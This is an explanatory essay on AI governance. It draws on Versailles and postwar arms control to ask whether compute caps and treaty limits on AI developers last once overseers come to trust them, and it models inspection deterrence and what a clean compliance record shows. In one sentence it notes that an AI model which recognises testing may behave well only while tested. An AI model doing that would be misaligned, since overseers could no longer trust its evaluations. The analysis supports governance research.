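# How limits on AI developers last or lapse once overseers trust them

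## Overseers, restrained parties and the kinds of limit

Governments sometimes restrict what another party may own, build or do because they do not trust it. The victors of the First World War restricted Germany in this way in 1919, and some researchers now propose similar limits for the companies and state programmes that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The distrust behind a limit can fade, either because the party behaves well for years or because a new danger makes it look harmless by comparison. The original reason for the limit is then gone, and whoever set it may repeal it, find another reason to keep it, or leave it formally in force but stop checking compliance. This is an old problem in arms control, and it matters for AI because a developer that expects its limits to lapse once it is trusted has a motive to look trustworthy, whatever it intends.

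### The terms

The *overseer* is the government, group of states, regulator or international body that sets or enforces a limit. The *restrained party* is the state or company that the limit binds. Under the Treaty of Versailles, the Allied powers were the overseer and Germany was the restrained party. For AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI developers everywhere, so that nobody builds AI far beyond human ability at every cognitive task before someone knows how to do it safely. The coalition would be the overseer, and any laboratory that trains large models would be a restrained party.

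A limit can be monitoring, a capability cap or a prohibition. *Monitoring* is inspection, reporting or technical measurement that shows the overseer what the restrained party does. In *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a United Nations study of the limits that victors placed on defeated states, Tanner (1992) counts 33,381 inspections in Germany by an Allied commission whose officers could go anywhere at any time. For AI, Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a treaty under which the United States and China would each declare any large training run in advance and let a joint body monitor it. Under this bargain, which Daley calls "warning", both states would keep developing AI, but neither would take the other by surprise.

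A *capability cap* limits how much of something the restrained party may have or use. The German army could have no more than 100,000 men. The draft by Scher and colleagues would bar any developer from training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations. A *prohibition* bans something in any quantity. Germany could have no tanks or submarines, not even commercial submarines, and the same AI draft would outlaw some research on algorithms.

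These forms are easy to combine. Scher and colleagues would leave training runs below 10^22 operations alone, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and forbid anything larger. But caps and prohibitions may not last equally well. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that states at war have generally kept complete bans on a weapon better than rules that allowed it in some circumstances, because a simple rule is easier to coordinate on. They also note that Washington and Moscow managed complicated numerical treaties, though with only two parties and in peacetime. The parties to a cap can always argue about the number. The Allies' ceiling for the German army began at 400,000 men in early discussions and came down in steps. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked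 for seven. Daley points out that no seismologist had derived either figure.

### What compute is, and why proposals limit it

Current AI models consist largely of numbers called weights, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. A *training run* sets the weights. Computers pass huge amounts of data through the model, measure how far its output falls from a target, and adjust the weights slightly, over and over. Developers do this arithmetic on specialised chips. *Compute* means the chips and the operations they perform. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

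Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, distinguish thresholds on total operations (FLOP) from thresholds on processing speed (FLOP per second). NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak in a number format that developers often use for training. At that speed, one chip would take nearly 32 years to reach 10^24 operations. A thousand would take under twelve days, though real runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Cluster size therefore matters a great deal to an overseer. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at full speed, would take about two years to reach the 10^24 cap.

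The cap in Scher and colleagues' treaty would also forbid new training runs on the scale of two models that anyone could download in 2025. They cite estimates of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120B.

An overseer's real worry is what a model can do, but compute is easier to control than the data and algorithms that AI development also needs. Data and algorithms are information, which people can easily copy and hide. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifiable controls are easier to place on chips because chips are physical assets. Few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that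 print the finest circuits. An overseer with access to those firms could count new chips as they leave the factory. Large data centres are also hard to conceal, since satellites reliably pick out facilities above 10 megawatts, or around 10,000 H100s. Daley adds that a big training run leaves evidence before the model is finished, when the run can still be stopped.

Compute is still an imperfect measure of capability. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, and Daley observes that "reasoning" models, which spend extra compute while answering, can gain abilities without a new training run. The existing stock of chips is also not fully visible. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total.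 Epoch was looking only for large sites and relied on public sources, so a government with inspectors and intelligence agencies should do better, though it would still start with gaps in its knowledge of where the chips are.

### How a limit ends

A limit's legal rule, its enforcement and the restrained party's compliance can end years apart, as they did under the Treaty of Versailles. Tanner dates secret German rearmament, under General Seeckt, to as early as 1920, when the inspectors had hardly begun work. A general inspection in the mid-1920s nonetheless found that Germany had met 95 per cent of the disarmament terms. The inspectors left for good on 1 February 1927, though observers with no right to inspect stayed until 1930. The obligations remained in law while Germany rearmed more or less openly from 1932, until Britain accepted a larger German navy in 1935 and Hitler sent troops into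 the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936.

So compliance failed first, then enforcement stopped, and the rule itself ended last. Trust alone does not easily explain why enforcement stopped, because the Allies knew of violations. Days before they agreed to withdraw the commission, German social democrats had told the *Manchester Guardian* that the German military was producing warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. Brigadier Morgan, the commission's British member, later claimed that the Allies agreed to the withdrawal to secure the Locarno Pact, the 1925 settlement between Germany and its western neighbours. Morgan was a participant with a grievance, so his claim is not conclusive, but Tanner's reading is similar. By then, the League's members worried more about a German alliance with Moscow than about German cheating.

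The example also shows why *release* should be distinguished from *erosion*. Release is a formal decision to lift a limit, while erosion is the weakening of a limit that stays formally in force, through non-enforcement, reinterpretation or technical change. The Versailles treaty allowed for release by letting the League of Nations' Council modify the ceilings on German armaments once Germany had joined the League. Germany joined in 1926, but the ceilings eroded and Germany then openly defied them. Technical change contributed to the erosion. The treaty restricted German armoured ships to 10,000 tons but did not limit the calibre of their guns, and German designers used this omission to build fast, heavily armed "pocket battleships".

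After the Second World War, limits more often ended by erosion. Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control and Ending the Russo-Ukrainian War*, writes that the limits in the peace treaties "were informally lifted" as the Cold War began, with Finland and Austria as the exceptions. Erosion and release are not always easy to tell apart, since the victors did revise the Italian treaty to permit a substantial build-up, which looks more like release. The difference still matters because a release has a date and someone who answers for it, and the overseer can attach conditions, including a return of the limit after a violation, whereas erosion may have no such moment. A compute cap could erode in the same way, since the figure of 10^24 could stay in a treaty for decades while the models it permits become steadily more capable.

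### Three relations between overseer and developer

For AI, the question of whether limits last once overseers trust those they restrain arises between a government and a company, between states bound by a treaty, and between an international body and all developers, and trust means something different in each case.

A government regulating a company can demand documents, levy fines and go to court. The Allies lacked these powers in Germany and had to threaten occupation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a rule makes the company the restrained party, and a company is less stable than a country. Germany could not move the armament works at Essen, where the Allies stationed eight officers, but a company can move a training run or its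 legal home to another jurisdiction. If another firm buys the company, a regulator who has spent years learning to trust its managers may find the same models and staff under new ones. States also change leaders, as Germany did in 1933, but a company's board can replace its leaders overnight without a sale, an election or a coup.

Restrained parties can also lobby. Weimar Germany tried to get round the control commission by dealing directly with the Allied ambassadors, until the Allies forbade it in 1922. A domestic company is much better placed to lobby because it employs voters, pays taxes and can hire the regulator's former staff. Some of the trust an overseer comes to feel may therefore result from the company's efforts to influence it.

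Under many treaties, each state is both overseer and restrained party. Harack and colleagues call a state the Prover when it demonstrates its own compliance and the Verifier when it checks another's. Release then requires a judgement from each side, and one may reach its judgement long before the other. The governments that make the promise also do not train the models themselves. In Daley's scheme, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to produce the records. Washington might come to trust Beijing's intentions while doubting its control over Chinese companies, or the reverse.

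An international body that oversees all developers faces another difficulty, because one laboratory's good conduct is little evidence of how the next one to enter the field will behave. Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, and would keep the limits until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, potentially for decades. Meeting that condition depends on scientific knowledge of how to control AI. A developer could therefore be fully trusted to be honest under such a treaty and still be subject to the limits, because an honest developer may still build something it cannot control.

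### Coerced and negotiated control

Arms control offers two models for the relation between overseer and restrained party. In his introduction to the United Nations volume, Tanner separates "post-war armament control" from "classic" arms control. In the first, victors dictate terms to a loser through measures that are unilateral, coercive and often punitive. Classic arms control takes place between adversaries and should build mutual confidence. Tanner holds that coercion stops post-war control from turning into lasting agreements. In *Postwar Arms Control*, Tanner (1993) likewise says that a lasting agreement on armaments is very unlikely after a war with a clear winner and loser.

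Tanner gives the reasons in his chapter on Versailles. Germany had no say in the terms. Its delegation offered to accept disarmament if Germany could join the League, if the other members reduced their arms and abolished conscription within two years, and if no foreign inspectors came. The Allies refused to negotiate, and German governments tried to revise the regime for as long as it lasted. German leaders also thought the terms left their country permanently open to armed pressure, so they rearmed in secret. Germans resented seeing foreign officers who had the right to enter any factory, and Tanner thinks this resentment eventually outweighed whatever security the inspections had provided.

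Overseers also have to agree with each other to keep up coercion. France wanted to punish violations by occupying territory, but Britain preferred diplomacy and suspected French motives. When the Allies moved the control commission from majority voting to unanimity in 1923, British officers gained a veto and the work slowed considerably. In a broader survey, Lamberth and Scharre conclude that reciprocity, the fear that others will answer a violation in kind, keeps states within arms agreements far more than legal status does. A victor that has accepted no limit itself cannot respond to a violation by dropping one.

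But Tanner's introduction overstates the case against coercion, and some of the evidence for this is his own. At the end of his Versailles chapter, he blames the failure less on the imposed terms than on the League's inability to move on to general disarmament. In his 1993 article, he finds that wars ending in stalemate, where nobody can dictate terms, are also a poor basis for arms limits. The volume also includes controls on German rearmament that lasted until 1986 and restrictions on Finland that lasted until 1990. Serge Sur, who wrote the volume's conclusion, suggests that imposed regimes may fail because they are not coercive enough, because the loser feels insulted while the victors lack the means to enforce the terms. He thinks that disarmament regimes survive, however they began, when they fit the restrained state's security needs as that state sees them, and that an imposed obligation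 can become an accepted one. This explains the long-lived cases better than coercion alone does.

AI policy already has a limit of the coerced type. In October 2022 the United States banned exports of high-performance AI chips to China, as Freethink's *Governing AGI* recounts, and China had no more say in the ban than Germany had in the limits imposed on it in 1919. An essay in Lawfare argues that three years of tightening controls opened no durable gap between the two countries and that the gap instead narrowed, but this doesn't show how narrow it would have become without the controls. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would be negotiated between its two founders but coerced for states that refuse to join, which would face sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their projects. A company under domestic law fits neither type well, because it cannot refuse the law but has usually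 had a voice in writing it. If Sur's test carries over, the company's equivalent of national security is its competitive position, and a cap that binds its rivals equally has a better chance of lasting than one that binds it alone.

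## What good conduct under limits tells an overseer

An overseer keeps learning about the restrained party while a limit lasts, and it may eventually conclude that it has little left to fear. Years of inspections may find no violations, the party may make a concession that a hostile party would be unlikely to make, a new government may replace the one that caused the trouble, or a common enemy may give both sides the same interests. A clean inspection record is less informative than it looks, because inspections give a hostile party a reason to behave. An overseer will still be tempted to rely on the record because it is the easiest of these signs to measure.

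### When inspection deters

Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. In the version that Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies to disarmament treaties, the party's payoff is zero if it complies. If it cheats and the inspector detects it, it loses an amount b. If it cheats and escapes detection, it gains an amount d. Inspection deters cheating when

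(chance of detection × b) > (chance of non-detection × d).

A common shorthand is that the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. This is correct if a party keeps its gain even after inspectors catch it, but Avenhaus assumes a party caught cheating gets only the penalty.

Suppose one inspection has a 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat. By Avenhaus's condition, the penalty must be more than 2.3 times the gain to deter cheating. If the party has to keep cheating through ten such inspections, the chance of being caught at least once is about 97 per cent, and a penalty worth 3 per cent of the gain is enough. So frequent inspection can make up for weak punishment if late detection is as good as early detection. Often it isn't, since an inspector who finds a secret bomb programme after the first test is too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* therefore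 adds a critical time to the model, which is the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose.

Avenhaus's model also helps explain why inspection is hard to sustain once it works. Inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, which harm both sides. If the party is certain to comply, the inspector does better by not inspecting. But if the inspector doesn't inspect, the party does better by cheating. Steady compliance is therefore not an equilibrium when the inspector can choose whether to inspect. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to commit to always inspecting, even when it expects the party to comply, and to announce credibly in advance how strict the inspections will be. Compliance can then be an equilibrium.

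Avenhaus recounts that in 1997 the city treasurer of Munich complained that ticket inspectors on public transport cost about twice as much as they collected in fines. If the inspectors had checked every passenger, everyone would have paid the fare and there would have been no fines to collect. An overseer that judges its inspectors by the number of violations they find will be inclined to dismiss them just when they are deterring everyone.

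### What a clean record is worth

In this hypothetical example, an overseer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a party is untrustworthy, meaning that it would break the limit if it could do so profitably. Each inspection has a 30 per cent chance of catching a party that is violating the limit, and inspectors never accuse an innocent one. Ten inspections find nothing.

If every untrustworthy party violates from the start, it has a 70 per cent chance of getting through each inspection, and a chance of 0.7^10, or about 0.028, of getting through all ten. A trustworthy party always gets through. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that the party is untrustworthy:

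(0.2 × 0.028) / (0.2 × 0.028 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 per cent.

Now suppose that half of untrustworthy parties would comply until the overseer lifted the limit, and violate only then. A party that is waiting passes every inspection, so an untrustworthy party's chance of ten clean results rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.028, or about 0.514. The same record now gives

(0.2 × 0.514) / (0.2 × 0.514 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.114, or 11.4 per cent.

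More inspections hardly help. They can rule out active violators but not those who are waiting, who made up 10 percentage points of the original 20. The chance that a developer is one or the other therefore cannot fall below 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11.1 per cent.

| Clean inspections | Untrustworthy, if none wait | Untrustworthy, if half wait | Untrustworthy, if all wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
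| 5 | 4.0% | 12.7% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 11.4% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 11.1% | 20% |

Conduct under limits is still good evidence of compliance, though it is weak evidence of what a party would do without them. In the case where half wait, the ten inspections leave only about a 0.3 per cent chance that the party is violating the limit now, which is what an overseer needs to know while the limit is in force. They leave an 11.1 per cent chance that the party is waiting, which matters if the overseer is thinking of lifting the limit.

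Real records can be even weaker evidence, because the calculation treats the inspections as independent. Ten visits that all miss the same hiding place are not much better than one. Iraq had a clean record with international nuclear inspectors before 1991 while it ran a secret weapons programme. An AI model that recognises when someone is testing it can also behave well only while the test lasts.

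The share of parties that wait also depends on the inspections. If detection is likely and the penalty severe, Avenhaus's condition holds for every untrustworthy party, so all of them comply and the record carries no information about character, as in the last column of the table. *Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* describes the same tension between states. A state that reliably rewards cooperation gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate, so their cooperation is weaker evidence of their intentions. A less responsive policy makes cooperation more credible when it comes, but gives up the benefits of cooperating with hostile states in the meantime. An overseer that promised early release in return for a clean record would likewise make the record less informative, because untrustworthy parties would have more reason to wait.

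A hostile party that complies for twenty years gives up twenty years of whatever it wanted, and its leaders may die, retire or lose interest in the meantime. Ten clean years should therefore be somewhat stronger evidence that a party is not hostile than ten clean inspections in one year. How much stronger depends on how patient a hostile party would be, which the overseer cannot observe.

### Signals, new governments and common enemies

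Better evidence would come from an act that a party biding its time would refuse to take. Kydd (2000) models states that try to reassure each other with costly signals in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. He finds that trustworthy states can do this if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. The signal has to be risky enough to deter a state that hopes to exploit the other side, but tolerable for one that wants to cooperate. Compliance under threat of punishment doesn't distinguish the two, because both kinds of state will comply.

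In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million men and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without first requiring NATO to do the same. A Soviet leader planning an attack would have needed those forces.

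Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists, doubt that such signals can do much. They hold that states have to assume the worst about each other's intentions, so even two peaceful states end up as rivals. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for it. This counts against the most pessimistic view, but a laboratory game has stated payoffs, while an overseer has to guess what the other side would gain by cheating.

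Signals also work less well when release would greatly increase the party's power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Nobody restrains the United States in this scenario, but its rivals, much like an overseer considering release, have to predict from its conduct today what it would do once other states could no longer check it.

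Patell and Guest examine one option, a public promise, in which the government would lose its reputation if it broke its word. An aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it had a decisive advantage, and then break it, because it would gain far more than it lost. They call this the "power shift" problem. A developer under a compute cap raises the same problem, because it has never had to decide what to do with a model above the cap.

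Patell and Guest leave open the possibility that reassurance could work. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would get one, so modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from going to war over it. But Patell and Guest see more promise in measures that change the stronger state's incentives, or remove the dangerous option altogether, than in signals that only convey information. They also expect such measures to be technically difficult.

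Their second difficulty, the "type shift" problem, is that intentions change. Kydd's model belongs to a tradition that treats a state as having a fixed character which others try to discover. But officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. A change of government can therefore give an overseer good reason to trust a state it rightly distrusted before, but the overseer then has to allow for another change later. A common enemy, by contrast, may lead an overseer to relax a limit without learning anything about the party's character. In 1919, as Tanner describes, British and American leaders already feared that a very weak German army could not hold back the Bolshevik revolution.

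### The dispute over how long to control Germany

The peacemakers at Versailles disagreed about whether any German conduct could justify ending the controls. The French prime minister refused to sign a treaty whose disarmament clauses would expire. The French thought a democratic Germany would want revenge as much as an imperial one. Woodrow Wilson told the other Allied leaders in February 1919 that they were morally entitled to disarm Germany and put it through "a generation of thoughtfulness", which implied that the controls should eventually end. He and Lloyd George assumed that a new democratic government would act in good faith and that Germany could later join the League of Nations as an equal.

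Other reasons for a time limit had little to do with Germany. The American delegation knew the US Senate would not accept posting American officers abroad permanently. Lloyd George had campaigned on abolishing Britain's large conscript army, and German disarmament would let him bring the troops home. According to Tanner, the conference for a long time failed to address what German disarmament was for. As a result, the Allies had no agreed test that Germany could pass.

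The compromise set no expiry date for the limits on German arms, but the inspectors would leave once Germany had disarmed. After that, Article 213 let the League's Council order an investigation by majority vote for as long as the treaty remained in force. France had wanted to oblige the Council to investigate after a violation. Wilson objected and secured wording that left the Council free to decide, so the long-term safeguard depended on governments choosing to use it.

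Burns and Urquidi (1968) point out in *Disarmament in Perspective* that another weakness in the division of labour was that the inspectors had authority only over clauses with a deadline. The treaty set 23 deadlines, which covered about half of the military conditions. Permanent bans, such as those on making tanks or poison gas and on trading in arms, had no deadline, and it was unclear who should supervise them before the League took over. The Allies had given their inspectors sweeping powers to destroy old weapons, a task they expected to finish by 31 March 1920, but had made much vaguer arrangements for preventing new ones.

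### Inspection and evasion

The treaty took effect nearly seven months after Germany signed it. Meanwhile, the German army demobilised with no Allied inspectors present, and hundreds of thousands of weapons passed to civilians. The inspectors therefore never had a reliable count of what Germany had started with, and they argued with the Germans and with each other about what it had already destroyed. They also had to decide what counted as war material. Sporting and military rifles were made with practically the same machinery, and nitrogen compounds could be used in fertiliser or gunpowder.

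German liaison officers, whose job was to help the inspectors, often delayed them instead. In January 1921 the naval commission reported that obstruction had almost stopped the destruction of war material. The inspectors offered informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of any hidden arms they revealed, and paid them from funds that Germany had to provide. Allied officers found 600 hidden gun barrels in one plant in Saxony.

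Most of the infractions the Allies recorded between 1920 and 1922 were missed deadlines, and these were hard to interpret. Germany was going through strikes, an attempted coup and an uprising in the Ruhr, its main industrial region. Both a willing government and a stalling one might well have fallen behind in such conditions. When the Allied leaders met at San Remo in April 1920, the Italian prime minister, Francesco Nitti, said that they could either accuse Germany of bad faith or accept that it faced real difficulties. He and Lloyd George thought the difficulties were real, while the French premier, Alexandre Millerand, thought Germany was acting in bad faith.

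The experts disagreed about Germany's intentions. Of the three heads of the army commission's sub-commissions, one thought that the German government and people wanted to disarm quickly, one thought that the authorities were deliberately causing delay, and the third reported that the government had made an effort. At Boulogne in June, French Marshal Foch's committee proposed a statement deploring Germany's "bad faith", and Lloyd George had the words changed to "lack of goodwill". In terms of the Bayesian example, the delays were about equally likely under either hypothesis, so they could not change the opinions the Allies already held.

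The Allies came closest to separating the hypotheses in May 1921, when they threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany met their demands on disarmament and reparations. By the autumn Germany had carried out most of the disarmament terms, which suggests that unwillingness had been at least part of the problem. But its compliance was poor evidence of good intentions, since a government planning to rearm later would also have given in to the threat.

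The Allies then began easing the controls. In 1922 they replaced the air commission with a smaller committee that needed German permission for most of its inspections. They offered to do the same for the army and navy once Germany had settled five remaining points, including converting arms factories and reforming the police. Germany refused, arguing that any further supervision was the League's responsibility. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations. Germany stopped cooperating, and inspections ceased for almost two years.

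When the inspectors returned, they made more than 2,000 visits in five months and found that Germany had met 95 per cent of the terms. Its remaining violations included keeping the General Staff, which the treaty had abolished, and training irregular forces. The share of terms met is a poor measure of danger, because an army that keeps its planners can rebuild much else. The Allies took these violations seriously enough to delay withdrawing from part of the Rhineland.

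The most serious evasion took place outside Germany, where the inspectors had no right to go. Article 205, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, let them go anywhere, but only within Germany. The German army arranged to build tanks at Kazan, experiment with poison gas at Saratov and train pilots at Lipetsk, all in the Soviet Union, while submarine crews trained in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. The inspectors had practically no chance of finding these sites, however many visits they made inside Germany. Tanner adds that the army did not tell its own political leaders how far its cooperation with the Soviets went. A German minister could therefore have given the Allies a false assurance in good faith.

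### What the Allies knew when they left

At Locarno in October 1925, Germany voluntarily accepted its western frontiers and the demilitarisation of the Rhineland. Germany gave no such guarantee of its frontiers with Poland and Czechoslovakia, but this was closer to one of Kydd's costly signals than anything it had done under an ultimatum. It joined the League in September 1926 and took a seat on its Council. On 12 December the Allies and Germany signed a protocol under which the army inspectors would leave at the end of January 1927. The Office of the Historian's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)* records that the two sides had by then settled more than half of the hundred-plus questions about German compliance that were open in June 1925. They left the disputes over fortifications and war material to diplomats, who reached a settlement on the day the inspectors left.

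The Allies seem to have known that Germany was cheating and no longer wanted to enforce the treaty. Burns and Urquidi report that, judging by captured German documents, the inspectors had found every significant infraction of 1920 to 1922, although they concede that people who break treaties may not write it down. After the press leak about the Soviet Union, a speaker in the German parliament repeated the charges and Moscow confirmed them, but the Allies still withdrew. Money was not the reason either, because Germany paid for the commissions.

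Misplaced trust partly explains the British decision, since British leaders had believed in German good faith since 1920. It cannot explain why France, which had never shared that belief, also agreed to the withdrawal. More plausibly, the Allies knew enough but no longer thought enforcement worthwhile. They wanted to preserve the Locarno settlement and keep Germany from allying with Moscow. The occupation of the Ruhr had also shown that using force could stop inspections altogether. In terms of Avenhaus's inequality, the chance of detection had stayed fairly high, at least inside Germany, but the penalty had fallen towards zero, where detection no longer deters violations.

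The Allies' tolerance was less foolish in 1926 than it looks now. Tanner estimates that, even if Germany had mobilised every man it had trained illegally, its army would have been smaller than the French active forces alone, and it had no heavy weapons. The knowledge Germany had kept through research and testing mattered later, because it was available to whatever government came next. The Allies' judgement was defensible for the Germany of Gustav Stresemann, the foreign minister who negotiated Locarno, but they could not judge how his successors would act.

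The League's right to investigate existed for exactly this situation. In 1924 and 1925 the Council had drawn up a scheme that would let teams of at least three experts from different countries enter and search. It asked Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria to confirm that they would cooperate, and none gave the assurance it wanted. The Council repeatedly postponed its final decisions during the Locarno negotiations. Germany was already a member of the Council when it settled the rules in December 1926.

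The only case that came before the Council under these rules concerned Hungary. In January 1928, Austrian customs officers at the Hungarian border stopped five railway wagons of machine-gun parts from Italy, labelled as machine parts. The Council could not establish where they were going, and it expressed regret at how Hungary had handled the affair. The Office of the Historian confirms that the Council never used its right of investigation against Germany. When Germany brought back conscription in March 1935, the Council passed a resolution condemning the decision and took no further action.

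## Limits that could be lifted only with others' consent

The League's right to investigate Germany had no effect because governments had to choose to use it. After the Second World War, several agreements instead made limits continue by default. By treaty, the limits on West Germany, Finland and Austria were to last until certain outsiders agreed to lift them, so an overseer that no longer worried about the restrained country did not have to do anything to keep them. Such a rule can make a limit last longer than the distrust behind it, and it did in all three countries. Meanwhile, what the three could build, buy or train changed a great deal, often without any change to the text.

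Tanner's volume has a chapter on each country, by Dankward Gerhold on West Germany, Pauli Järvenpää on Finland and Heinz Vetschera on Austria.

### West Germany's limits inside an alliance

The outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 convinced Western governments that they needed German soldiers. In 1952 NATO's members set a target of 90 divisions, which they could not reach without German manpower. France, still afraid of West Germany, proposed a joint European army in which France would have had a large say over German rearmament, but the French parliament shelved the plan in August 1954. That October seven states (Belgium, Britain, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) founded the Western European Union (WEU) instead, and West Germany joined NATO the following May.

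As a condition of entry, the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised that his country would not manufacture nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. West Germany also gave up making strategic bombers, long-range missiles, most other guided missiles, warships above 3,000 tons, submarines above 350 tons and influence mines, which explode when they sense a ship nearby. The WEU treaty made these commitments binding.

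The bans covered only production, so West Germany could still buy the conventional weapons abroad, probably from its allies, who could control what it got. The bans applied to West Germany alone, but the treaty also regulated the weapons stocks that all seven members kept on the European mainland, though not those in Britain.

### How the agency checked

In 1955 the WEU set up an Armaments Control Agency in Paris, with a staff of 52. The agency had to confirm that West Germany was not making prohibited weapons and that every member's stocks on the mainland stayed within agreed levels. Early each year it sent the members a questionnaire about the weapons they held, where they kept them, and what they expected to make, buy or export. It compared the replies with NATO's figures, national budgets, newspapers, trade journals and advertisements.

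Inspectors usually worked in groups of three and gave at least five working days' notice, though the director could shorten this in special cases. At a depot, they worked out the expected stock from the records and then did a count, taking only samples of the ammunition because there was so much of it. Factories were harder to check because output could change unexpectedly, for example when raw materials became more expensive, and inspectors needed several years at the same plant before their estimates were accurate enough. Between 1968 and 1973 they made about 70 inspections a year, or ten per member state on average, far fewer than Allied officers had made in Germany after the First World War.

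The agency's legal powers were also incomplete. In 1957 the members signed a convention to help the agency enter private firms, with a tribunal to hear disputes, but France never ratified it and it never came into force. West Germany passed a law to carry it out anyway. Gerhold thinks the controls worked satisfactorily because the West Germans wanted to show that they were complying. He adds that German authorities could have investigated under national law if a company had refused to let the inspectors in.

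France and Britain were less cooperative. According to CVCE's *Armaments control*, a short history from a research centre in Luxembourg, Britain classed its depots on the mainland as NATO facilities, which reduced the agency's access to them. France failed to declare Mirage fighters that it had built for Israel but not delivered. The agency was also supposed to control stocks of nuclear weapons on the mainland once a member had begun effective production there. In February 1959, a minister told the British parliament in a written answer that no member had yet done so (Hansard, 1959). When France later built nuclear weapons, it refused to put them under WEU supervision.

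The fear that West Germany would exceed its limits faded quickly. West Germany took until the end of 1963 to raise the twelve divisions its allies wanted. Britain, meanwhile, decided in 1957 to withdraw forces from the mainland, and France began asking the agency to check that members met their minimum levels as well as that they stayed within their maximums.

Only three years after the treaty, France was willing to work around the ban on German nuclear weapons, though it had wanted the treaty's limits more than any other state. In January 1957 the French and West German defence ministers signed a secret protocol on developing weapons together, including atomic ones. That November the new French minister, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, proposed that German researchers join French scientists in France. As CVCE points out, West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory,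 but nothing stopped it from helping to make them in France. France wanted to keep control of the work, so it was not acting simply out of trust. A ban on large AI training runs within a country's borders would leave the same gap if its researchers could join a project abroad.

### How West Germany got its limits changed

The list of banned conventional weapons could be changed only if the West German government requested it, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe recommended it, and the WEU Council approved it by a two-thirds majority, which meant five of its seven members. France therefore could not block a change alone, although its fears were the main reason for the limits. The NATO commander could block one, but he was an American general who needed capable German forces. The procedure did not cover nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

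The arrangement worked much as its designers intended. In May 1961 the Council allowed West Germany to build eight destroyers of up to 6,000 tons, twice the original limit, and removed the ban on influence mines. In Hansard (1961), the British government explained that the restrictions on conventional weapons were "not immutable" and that the treaty's drafters had foreseen the need to revise them.

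West German officers learned early how to win the commander's support. Gerhold recounts an admiral's story that in 1955 the navy, wanting higher ceilings on its forces, pretended to forget a letter on a desk at NATO headquarters. The letter described a mission that would need a larger fleet. It came back about a month later with the commander's signature, and after difficult negotiations the WEU raised the ceilings. NATO commanders later presented West German wishes as their own proposals, so the ministers who approved the proposals could not tell that they came from West Germany.

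Gerhold counts eleven changes to the production bans, six of which concerned only the navy. One change, in 1968, tightened the limits. West Germany was about to launch a nuclear-powered merchant ship, and the Council banned it from building nuclear propulsion for warships, which West Germany had not asked for. Its allies seem to have thought that it would soon want nuclear submarines. Gerhold also suggests that France, which had launched its first nuclear-powered vessel a year earlier, may have wanted to protect its lead, though he has no direct evidence for this and writes from a German point of view. The ban shows that members could still add a limit after West Germany had been their ally for thirteen years.

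The production bans had applied only to West Germany since 1954, but at first they had little effect. West German companies were busy rebuilding the country and became interested in making weapons only in the early 1960s, and the Council usually raised a limit when the West German armed forces needed it. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, shipyards that had run short of domestic orders looked for customers abroad. Other countries wanted warships larger than West Germany was allowed to build, and some large orders went to its neighbours. The NATO commander could not recommend changing the limits to help exports, because he was responsible only for the alliance's defence.

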